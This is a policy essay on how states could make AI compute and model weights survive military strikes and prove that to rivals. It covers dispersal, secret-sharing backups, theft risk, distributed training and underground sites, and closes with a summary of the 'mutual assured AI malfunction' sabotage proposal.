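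According to Reuters' sources, the single campus of 26 square kilometers will probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centers underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. They were also adding drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. The first phase would stay in place with some extra protection.

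Dispersing data centers would give the UAE more sites to defend, and Iran might need to hit only one of them to frighten investors. If an attacker has that aim, interceptors that visibly work may discourage more attacks than spare computing capacity would.

The UAE hadn't announced any of this. Reuters relied on six anonymous sources and couldn't tell how close the plan was to final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. If the government wants Iran to believe an attack would fail, it will eventually have to say more, though it has good reason to wait until the new sites exist.

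The strikes may already have hurt the project commercially. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, still hadn't signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The delay could have other causes, and OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress.

### Ukraine's data abroad

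In February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament prepared for an attack by loosening a law that had kept most government data on servers inside the country. Early in the war, a Russian cruise missile hit a government data center, but officials had already started copying important records to data centers elsewhere in Europe with help from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

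Amazon sent in suitcase-sized storage devices. Ukrainians loaded them with land, tax and other records, and couriers carried them out through Poland. Amazon put the total at more than 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes, by the end of 2022. Like Ukraine's ministries before the law changed, some of the Gulf customers in March 2026 had a safe place to put their data but no legal right to use it.

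Ukrainian officials spoke openly about the transfer and publicly gave Amazon an award for its help. This was fairly safe to reveal, because the copies were protected partly by distance and partly by the threat of retaliation. Russia couldn't bomb them without attacking other European countries, many of them NATO members.

RUSI's analysts cite Ukraine's success in expanding online public services during the war as evidence that hosting data abroad makes a country more resilient. It is much weaker evidence that this resilience deters attacks, because Ukraine moved most of the data after the invasion had begun. Russia also wanted territory and control of the government, which it could still hope to win even if all the data survived.

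### Why a copy of the data isn't enough

A copied tax register is as useful as the original once there is a computer to run it on. Ukraine's ministries could rent existing computers from cloud companies. Amazon's Gulf customers did the same in 2026, and it worked because a bank's software needs only a small share of the world's servers.

A large AI program would have more trouble. It depends on compute, meaning AI chips and the power and networks they need, and chips can't be copied over a network. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. If an attack destroyed a 1-gigawatt cluster, its owner would have to persuade other users to give up an enormous number of chips, or wait for new chips and a site with enough power to run them.

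Companies did not train frontier AI models at the damaged Amazon sites or on Ukraine's government servers, so these cases provide little direct evidence of how a frontier training site would fare. Ordinary cloud work is easy to split up and restart elsewhere, but a large training run usually needs thousands of chips working closely together. Developers can still spread some training over several sites.

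The buildings share a weakness because their chillers and generators often stand outside, where a small drone can reach them. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. The chips might survive such an attack, and the length of the outage would then depend on how quickly the owner could replace the cooling equipment.

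## What a state could show about surviving copies of its AI models

An attack that wrecks a data center's chips may do no lasting harm to the AI model that was running on them. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and its owner can copy it like any other file. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. In 2022, Ukraine moved 10 petabytes of records abroad, as much data as 5,000 copies of a model that size.

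Weights are the easiest part of an AI program to protect from destruction, because a state can hide many copies on hard drives without needing a site inside a mountain. But every extra copy gives thieves another place to look. Unlike stealing uranium, copying weights leaves the original intact, so the owner may never notice the theft.

### Ten copies or ten shares

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state keeps ten full copies in ten places, and that each has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one survives is

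1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent

Suppose also that each copy has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a rival gets at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Doubling the number of copies would barely improve survival and would raise the risk of theft to 33 percent. Encrypting the copies helps, but then the owner has to protect the key. If the only key is in one building, a single bomb can make all ten copies useless.

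Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, gets around this. It turns a secret into shares so that any three (or another chosen number) can rebuild it, but fewer reveal nothing. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and draws the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x². The shares are the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which are 12, 23, 40 and so on. Only one curve of this type passes through three given points, so anyone with three shares can find it and read off its height at x = 0, which is 7. With only two shares, the curve could have any height at x = 0. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that two shares don't narrow the possibilities at all.

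The table uses the same 50 percent and 2 percent for each site.

| Arrangement | Owner can rebuild the weights after an attack | Rival can rebuild them after a year of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full copies | 99.9% | 18% |
| Ten shares, any two needed | 98.9% | 1.6% |
| Ten shares, any three needed | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Twenty shares, any four needed | 99.9% | 0.06% |

Twenty shares protect against destruction as well as ten full copies do, with a tiny fraction of the theft risk. Each share is as large as the original file, but a national program can easily store 40 terabytes.

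A cheaper method is to encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file widely and split only the key into shares. This works only if the encryption remains unbroken for years. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models have found flaws in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. The security of Shamir's method doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so a state worried about such discoveries could pay for the extra storage and split the weights themselves into shares.

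These figures all assume that what happens at one site has no effect on the others. The Gulf attacks showed that this assumption can fail badly when an enemy targets several sites at once. If there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker has found every site and can destroy them all, the owner has at most an 80 percent chance of recovering the file, however it is divided. Thefts at different sites can also share a cause, such as a flaw in software that every site uses or an administrator with access to all of them. A 1 percent yearly chance of theft from a shared cause would raise the theft risk for ten shares from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

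A thief who keeps every stolen share has about a 27 percent chance of holding three of the ten after a decade. The owner can cut this risk to below 1 percent by replacing the whole set every year with new shares that don't combine with old ones.

However, splitting protects only backups. A data center needs the weights in usable form to run a model, so any site that uses the model to serve customers or do research is still a target for theft.

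### What a rival could check

A state that wanted to convince a rival its weights would survive could start by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, made with a hash function. This function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one number in the file changes the string completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make a second file that produces the same string.

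An owner that publishes the fingerprint of a model file can later show inspectors that a restored backup is identical to that file. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the file is a powerful model or that any backups exist. If saboteurs altered the weights before the owner took the fingerprint, a backup that matches it would contain the same damage. Publishing the fingerprint also helps thieves slightly, since they can use it to confirm that a stolen file is genuine.

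A challenge-and-response test can show that someone is storing the data now. The owner encrypts the file, cuts it into blocks of about 4 kilobytes and takes a fingerprint of each. It then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until only one remains, and gives that one to the rival. At any time, the rival can request randomly chosen blocks. The owner must return them with the few dozen fingerprints that connect each block to the fingerprint the rival holds.

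If 1 percent of the blocks are missing and the rival asks for 500, the owner will pass only about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The rival receives just 2 megabytes of encrypted data, which it can't use.

The owner could still cheat by keeping one copy and responding to checks as if it had ten. Giving each site different data isn't enough, because anyone with three of Shamir's shares can calculate the other seven when asked. Cryptographers address this by putting each copy through its own slow transformation, so that the owner can't produce a missing copy before the deadline. Filecoin, a commercial storage network, uses this approach to check that providers store what they are paid to store.

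Response times can also show that copies are in different places, because signals take longer to travel farther. The same delay limits how far apart AWS can put its zones. If the rival puts one computer in each of two cities 1,000 kilometers apart, and both get answers within a millisecond, there must be data near each computer. But the rival then knows that each copy is within 100 kilometers of its computer, an area of about 31,000 square kilometers. A hard drive is easy to hide in an area that large, but the rival's spies would know where to start looking.

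In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem with American policy. They want the United States to publicly deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems, mostly by threatening consequences, but they note that naming assets as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability.

Storage tests also can't show that the encrypted data contains a working model. An owner could fill its drives with random numbers, fingerprint them and pass every challenge.

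In a demonstration run, the model's owner could shut down its main sites in front of foreign observers, rebuild the weights from backups and run the model somewhere else. The observers could bring difficult new problems and compare the model's answers before and after the shutdown. Loading 2 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than half an hour, so most of the work would be gathering the shares, keys, software and staff.

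A successful run would show that the backups were complete and undamaged, and that the owner had enough chips to use them. It would show much less about recovery from a real attack, when the owner would not choose the date and the people who knew the procedure might be dead. The owner might also have kept a hidden connection to a site it claimed to have shut down. Running a model for a few observers takes far fewer chips than serving a country. The observers would also learn the location of at least one backup site, unless the owner let them use the model only remotely, which would make cheating easier.

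A more basic problem is that these proofs may not deter anyone, because a rival should already assume that any competent program has a spare copy of its weights. Unlike a hall full of centrifuges, a 2-terabyte file costs very little to copy. If the rival already puts the chance of a surviving copy at 95 percent, even the most elaborate test can raise its estimate by only 5 points. The tests would matter more if the rival had some reason to think that the owner kept its weights in one place.

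### Published weights

Some developers instead publish their weights on the internet. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. Anyone can download them from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Once people around the world have copied such a file, no attack could plausibly destroy every copy. A rival also doesn't need a cryptographic test, because it can download the weights and run them.

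A state can also disperse copies of a model by publishing its weights, but it can't reverse this. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In the earlier calculation, publishing raises the chance of survival to nearly 100 percent, but it also raises the chance that a rival gets the model to 100 percent. A state that wants its AI program to give it a lead over others therefore can't protect its best model this way.

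Open models, whose weights are published, limit how much an attacker could gain by destroying secret ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched it on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

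If an attack somehow erased every copy of the leading closed model, its owner could download Kimi and resume from roughly where the best released models had been three months earlier. A government that refused to rely on a Chinese model could use Ergo instead and lose about six months of progress. The loss could be larger, since, as Raschka points out, companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

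Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Kimi's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per number, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and that a machine with a single consumer graphics card has basically no chance of running the model.

### How well companies guard their weights

The 2 percent theft risk in the calculation was invented, and it may be too low for companies facing a foreign intelligence service. The usual measure of a company's security against theft is a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation. As *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes it, a company at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, one at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and one at level 5 could plausibly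 stop most of those hackers' top-priority operations.

Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 (December 4 report, relayed in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If so, the two companies can keep out criminals but can't reliably keep out a government.

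There is other evidence of weak security. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the companies are trying to improve, partly by hiring from American intelligence agencies.

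The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company it stole them from might also keep quiet out of embarrassment.

If the yearly risk of theft at each site were 10 percent instead of 2, a state with ten full copies would have a 65 percent chance of having at least one stolen within the year. If it split the file into ten shares, any three of which could rebuild it, the chance of losing enough shares to expose the file would be 7 percent. Poor security therefore makes splitting backups more valuable, but it also makes every working copy riskier to keep.

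A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that American security agencies have accused China of doing this on a large scale. Hiding or splitting the weights does not protect against distillation.

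The possibility of theft also affects a rival's reasons for attacking. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and could use it to stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A rival that expects to share in the leader's progress has less reason to bomb the leader's AI program. By the same logic, securing the leader's weights against theft could make an attack more tempting.

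Stronger security also tends to make dispersal harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for security level 5, which the task force behind it hopes companies can reach by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep weights inside isolated groups of machines, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the limit were 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to send out 2 terabytes.

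The same limit would apply to the owner, so it would have to move large backups on encrypted drives. The draft allows more than one protected site, so a company could meet the standard and still have spare copies. But each spare would need the same kind of expensive building and vetted staff, and a rival might reasonably guess that there were only two or three.

An arms control agreement could reduce the number of copies further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, under security that another country can check, so that monitors can see every use of the model. A state that accepted this would find it hard to justify ten hidden backups. The monitors would also know which buildings held the weights.

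### What a surviving copy can't replace

Even perfect backups would preserve only what the program had already achieved. To continue an interrupted training run, the owner would also need the data, the code and the extra numbers that training software keeps for each weight. Those numbers can raise the size of a trillion-weight file to roughly 14 terabytes, which is still small enough to back up in many places.

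The owner can't back up the chips. Suppose the next model needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and an attack leaves 10,000. If the remaining chips work just as efficiently, training will take 900 days.

Surviving weights would give their owner a head start, because it wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch. Kimi's technical blog describes K3.1 Pro as an earlier model, Kimi K3, that Moonshot improved with much more computing. Although Moonshot already had K3's weights, it still needed a great many chips to improve them.

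Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be valued increasingly for their ability to do AI research. That would make a surviving copy more like the scientists who rebuilt Iraq's nuclear program after 1981. But unlike those scientists, who could plan and design without their reactor, an AI model can't do anything without chips to run on.

A saved model also becomes outdated quickly. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. A state that kept its weights but lost its chips would fall behind at the same rate until it could train new models.

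## What a state could show about surviving computing power

A state can hide copies of a model on hard drives, but not a data center campus that uses as much electricity as a city. Rivals can already find much of a country's computing power in satellite images and public records. These sources don't show how quickly the surviving chips could take over the work of the lost ones, so a state could add the most by showing this.

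### How concentrated frontier compute is

In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 96 large AI data centers with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

| Site | Owner | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
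| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These four sites have about 23 percent of the tracked power capacity. New Carlisle alone has 7 percent, so an attacker who destroyed it would leave most American compute running.

Individual companies are more exposed. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of four large sites. Epoch's estimates and projections put their combined capacity at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 46 percent of it at New Carlisle. Anthropic shares other sites and may use some that Epoch doesn't track, so its dependence on New Carlisle is probably lower than that.

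Competition between companies has dispersed American compute without anyone planning it. A strike on New Carlisle would hurt Anthropic badly but leave OpenAI's chips in Abilene untouched. A government that merged its companies into one project on one campus would give up this protection.

China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2.

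### Buildings, power and cooling

AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centers have rows of cooling units on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts find these units on satellite images, along with backup generators and electrical substations. They count and measure the fans, then estimate the power of the computers inside. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. American builders normally need air quality permits for their generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the owner's name.

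About 80 percent of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The analysts sometimes do worse, as when they first put Microsoft's Wisconsin site at 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

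A state would give away little by confirming the size of a campus that Epoch has already measured, but size doesn't show whether another campus could replace it. Showing that the surviving campuses have spare power and cooling would be more useful. Foreign observers could ask the state to run a campus at full load for a day while they watched its heat output with thermal cameras. They would then know which campuses could take on extra work, but also which ones the program most depended on.

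The state could also have engineers disconnect some cooling equipment and replace it from stock while observers timed them. Since Amazon badly misjudged its repairs in the Gulf, a government might want to run this test for its own benefit first.

### Chips

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside a building. Epoch usually infers them from who owns the site, when it opened and which chips the owner was buying at the time. It estimates worldwide totals from financial reports and analysts' figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the total as of January 2026.

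Epoch compares the sites it has found with its worldwide total and concludes that those sites hold about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. So roughly half of the world's AI chips can't be located from public evidence. Intelligence agencies surely know more, and many of the missing chips may be scattered across small sites that would be hard to combine. Still, this gives a rival a reason to expect some chips to survive a strike, even if the state reveals nothing.

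A state could prove that it has a certain number of chips by solving a timed computing problem set by observers. If 100,000 chips need an hour to solve it, 10,000 would need about ten hours, so a correct answer within the hour shows that the chips exist and work. The observers don't have to know where the chips are, but they also can't tell whether the chips are in one building or fifty, or whether the state borrowed them for the day.

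The test also reveals how much computing power the program can use on a single task. A rival that had expected less could then see more value in delaying the program.

A chip count doesn't show what the chips are for, either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Epoch has the same problem in the United States, where AI companies often keep their rental deals secret.

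### How training works across several sites

Spreading a program across five campuses makes it more resilient only if the campuses can work on the same model. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model. At each training step, every site processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then exchange and average their results and update their copies, so that all the copies match before the next step.

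Distance slows the exchange because a signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, and because the results that sites exchange can be as large as the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters and needs about 1.8 million steps, so each step can last at most 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. With links that carry 6 petabits a second, each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if computing stops during every exchange, the run lasts at most 5 days longer than it would at one site.

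The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and engineering work. Power is the main reason to spread out, since requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months in the United States.

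Companies already train models across multiple sites, though the sites are often fairly close together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained at many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as one trained at a single site. Google split its training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, which would help little against a large attack on the area.

Microsoft has gone further, announcing in November 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, quotes a Microsoft executive as saying the company's network supports up to 400 terabits a second. That is a fifteenth of what Epoch's example requires, but the model in that example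 is about 25 times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In a 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training ran at more than 96 percent of its normal speed, according to Aigazine. Other tests have been much smaller. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes one that used 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, with links spanning 120 kilometers.

### Training that continues when a site drops out

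In the method above, every site waits for all the others, so one failure can stop the whole run. Google has tested a method that suits a national AI program under attack much better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model without waiting for the rest. After each step, a group sends one of the model's 24 pieces to a central program, which merges the versions from whichever groups have reported and sends the result back. If a group stops reporting, the central program leaves it out of the merge, and the group can copy the current model from another group when it returns.

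They tested this with simulated failures, assuming that each chip breaks about once a year. With 1.2 million simulated chips, a chip fails more than once a minute. Eight groups still spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can drop broken chips and continue with fewer. The resulting models scored about the same on standard tests. The experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

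Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. This run is the best evidence so far that distant sites can train a model together without a special network. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 200 times as large. Losing a campus permanently is also a much more serious problem than losing a chip until it is repaired, and the central program would need a backup too.

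*Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet. It calls slow links "the major obstacle to competitive throughput," though its analysis suggests that the problem eases as models grow. Epoch AI thinks such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

China publicizes how widely its computing power is dispersed. Hanso (2025) cites 2023 counts of 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, relays a Chinese claim that a network joining 40 cities reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Such numbers help an attacker very little, but they are poor evidence of resilience because they don't show that the sites have ever trained a large model together.

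A state could provide that evidence by starting a training run on several campuses and letting observers choose one to disconnect. If the state chose, it would pick the campus it needed least. The observers could check that training continued and measure how much it slowed. If a fifth of the chips were disconnected for a week, the program would lose only about a day and a half of training. The test would confirm that the campuses were linked without requiring the state to reveal the routes between them.

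### What losing a campus would cost

Suppose a training run would take 100 days on five campuses of equal size. If an attack at the start destroys two of them, the other three have 60 percent of the chips and need 100 / 0.6, or about 167 days. Now suppose another program has the same number of chips, but 60 percent of them are on one campus. If it loses that campus, the run takes 100 / 0.4, or 250 days.

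| Equal campuses destroyed | Length of the run (days) | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 125 | 25 |
| Two of five | 167 | 67 |
| Three of five | 250 | 150 |
| Four of five | 500 | 400 |

An attacker has to destroy three equal campuses to cause the same delay as destroying the one large campus. But each additional loss adds more delay than the one before, so dispersal protects much better against a few hits than against a campaign that hits nearly every campus.

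Even if long links add 5 percent to the length of the run, a dispersed program with two campuses lost finishes in 175 days, still far fewer than 250. The timing of the attack also matters. If the program loses the two campuses on day 50 and the weights survive, the remaining half of the work takes 83 days instead of 50, and the run ends on day 133.

These delays are short compared with the years by which bombing can set back a nuclear program, but AI leads are short too. A 150-day delay would exceed Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag, while a 67-day delay would not, so the size of the largest campus could determine whether an attack lets a rival catch up.

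### Moving chips from users to training

Developers also use chips to answer customers' questions, and in an emergency they could switch some of these to training. The next table assumes that half of each program's chips were serving customers before the attack, that these chips were spread across the campuses in the same way as the training chips, and that they train models equally well.

| Surviving serving chips moved to training | Two of five equal campuses lost | Campus with 60% of chips lost |
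|---|---|---|
| None | 167 days | 250 days |
| Half | 111 days | 167 days |
| All | 83 days | 125 days |

If the dispersed program moved half of its surviving serving chips, it would finish only 11 days late, but users would be left with 30 percent of the service they had before. If it moved all of them, it would finish early but serve nobody. That might be tolerable for chatbot users, but less so for hospitals or an army fighting the war in which the attack took place.

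Google's experiments suggest that the switch could be efficient. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues doubled the number of chips for half of a run's computing, the run took 75 percent of its original time, exactly as expected if no capacity was wasted. Conventional training gained nothing from the same extra chips. The model had only 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Epoch adds that a growing share of training consists of generating data and letting models practice on tasks, work that is easier to split between sites.

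A government could also take over chips from other companies. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts.

Rivals can see how popular a country's AI services are, but not how quickly it could switch the chips running them to other work. A state could demonstrate that speed by cutting service on an announced day and moving the chips to a training run that observers were already measuring. Customers around the world would notice the slowdown, making the drill harder to fake. The drill would also show rivals how much civilian disruption the state was willing to accept.

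### Putting data centers underground

A state could instead try to make each campus harder to destroy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this is impractical because building a large data center deep underground can take three to five times as long as building a standard one and pushes total spending into "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. They cite no source for either figure.

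Epoch's cost model allows a rough check of the second. Under the model, an ordinary data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. Building underground raises the construction cost but not the cost of the chips. The multipliers of three and five below are guesses.

| Size | Above ground | Construction costs three times as much | Construction costs five times as much |
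|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $38 billion | $62 billion | $86 billion |
| 2.3 gigawatts | $86 billion | $140 billion | $195 billion |
| 5 gigawatts | $190 billion | $310 billion | $430 billion |

The middle row uses the size that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects for Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028, the largest planned site on its list. "Several hundreds of billions" is therefore plausible for a 5-gigawatt site, but such a site would cost $190 billion even above ground. A 1-gigawatt site would reach $300 billion only if burial made construction about 23 times as expensive. The claimed cost is probably too high for a campus of today's size.

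The claim about time is harder to test but matters more. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If building underground tripled a two-year construction time, the site would open four years late. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months. At that rate it would rise about 28-fold in four years, though known plans for 2028 imply slower growth. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a buried site would be very hard to enlarge, and that saboteurs could interfere throughout construction. A rival would also have years to attack before the site was finished.

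A 1-gigawatt site also has to get rid of at least a gigawatt of heat, so its owner can't seal it inside a mountain. Iran had the same problem at Fordow, which needed ventilation. A state might put only the chips underground and leave the cooling equipment outside. An attack on the surface could then shut the site down, but the chips, which are the most expensive part, would survive, and the state could restart the site after replacing the cooling equipment.

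A small buried reserve looks more practical than a buried frontier campus. A 100-megawatt site would cost about $8.6 billion even if burial made construction five times as expensive. With Abilene's mix of chips, it would hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the world's largest AI data center had in September 2024. It couldn't train the next frontier model quickly, but it could keep existing models running for the government and its researchers.

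For large-scale training, dispersal is far cheaper. Epoch's network for 23 sites costs $410 million, while tripling the construction cost of one gigawatt of capacity adds $24 billion.

A state could prove that it had a buried site by inviting observers in, as North Korea did at Yongbyon, but they would learn its location and part of its layout. It could hide the location by letting them test the site remotely, but then they couldn't confirm that it was underground.

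### Replacement chips and skilled staff

After a large attack, the owner would need new chips, and countries differ greatly in their ability to get them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI traces much of the gap to memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. So a Chinese program that lost a large campus would probably take much longer to replace it than an American program would. Anyone can learn this from company filings and analysts' reports.

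A stockpile would shorten the wait. Spare servers for a tenth of a 1-gigawatt campus would cost about $2.6 billion, and they would lose value every year as better chips came out. Older chips may be a cheaper reserve, since Google found that its looser method could mix chip generations without hurting the model. Either reserve would need a site with enough power and cooling.

To show that it had a stockpile of chips, a state could give observers a list of serial numbers, let them pick a few hundred at random, and bring those chips to a neutral place for testing. The observers wouldn't see the warehouse, but they also couldn't be sure that the chips hadn't come out of a working data center. The state should be more careful about naming its suppliers of scarce parts, because a rival could target them next.

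Chips are also useless without people who can install and run them. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes skilled workers among the resources a rival might try to degrade, along with chips, electricity, water and data. A country can train more workers, but only slowly and at high cost. Research papers and professional profiles already identify many of the specialists.

A state could say that it has several teams that can restart a training run, and prove it by letting observers choose which team runs the next drill. It should not publish the team members' names or workplaces, since an attacker could target them, as Israel did with Iran's nuclear scientists.

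### What is credible to reveal

The best disclosures are easy for a rival to check and hard for it to use. This ranking starts with the most worthwhile.

| Rank | What the state reveals | How well a rival could check it | How much it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training continues after observers disconnect a campus of their choice | Well | Little, if all the campuses are already known |
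| 2 | Chips that serve users can quickly switch to training | Well | Little |
| 3 | Total chips and power, and the largest campus's share | Fairly well, against public estimates | Little, unless one campus dominates |
| 4 | A stock of spare chips | By sampling | Somewhat, if it can trace the warehouse |
| 5 | Several teams able to restart training | Only through drills | A great deal, if it learns their names |
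| 6 | A finished underground site | Only through a visit | A great deal |
| 7 | Addresses of unknown sites, network routes and suppliers of scarce parts | Easily | Most of all |

The first disclosure is persuasive because a weak program would struggle to imitate it. If 60 percent of the chips were on one campus, the observers would ask to disconnect that campus, and training would slow to 40 percent of its normal speed. A state in that position would do better to refuse the test until it had opened more campuses, even though refusing might make the rival suspicious.

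## The proposal that AI projects stay open to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the leading AI projects are easy to disrupt, that this discourages any country from trying to dominate the others, and that governments should agree to keep the projects vulnerable. This conflicts with the strategy of a state that proves its AI training would survive an attack, which may hope to make sabotage pointless. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

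"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds, even if the rival has attacked nobody, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

### Why rivals would sabotage a leading project

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost every cognitive task. A state with sole control of it might invent weapons that could disarm even a nuclear power. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them, so they would want to act while they still could. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. They add that a state might lose control of a superintelligence,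 which would alarm even its allies.

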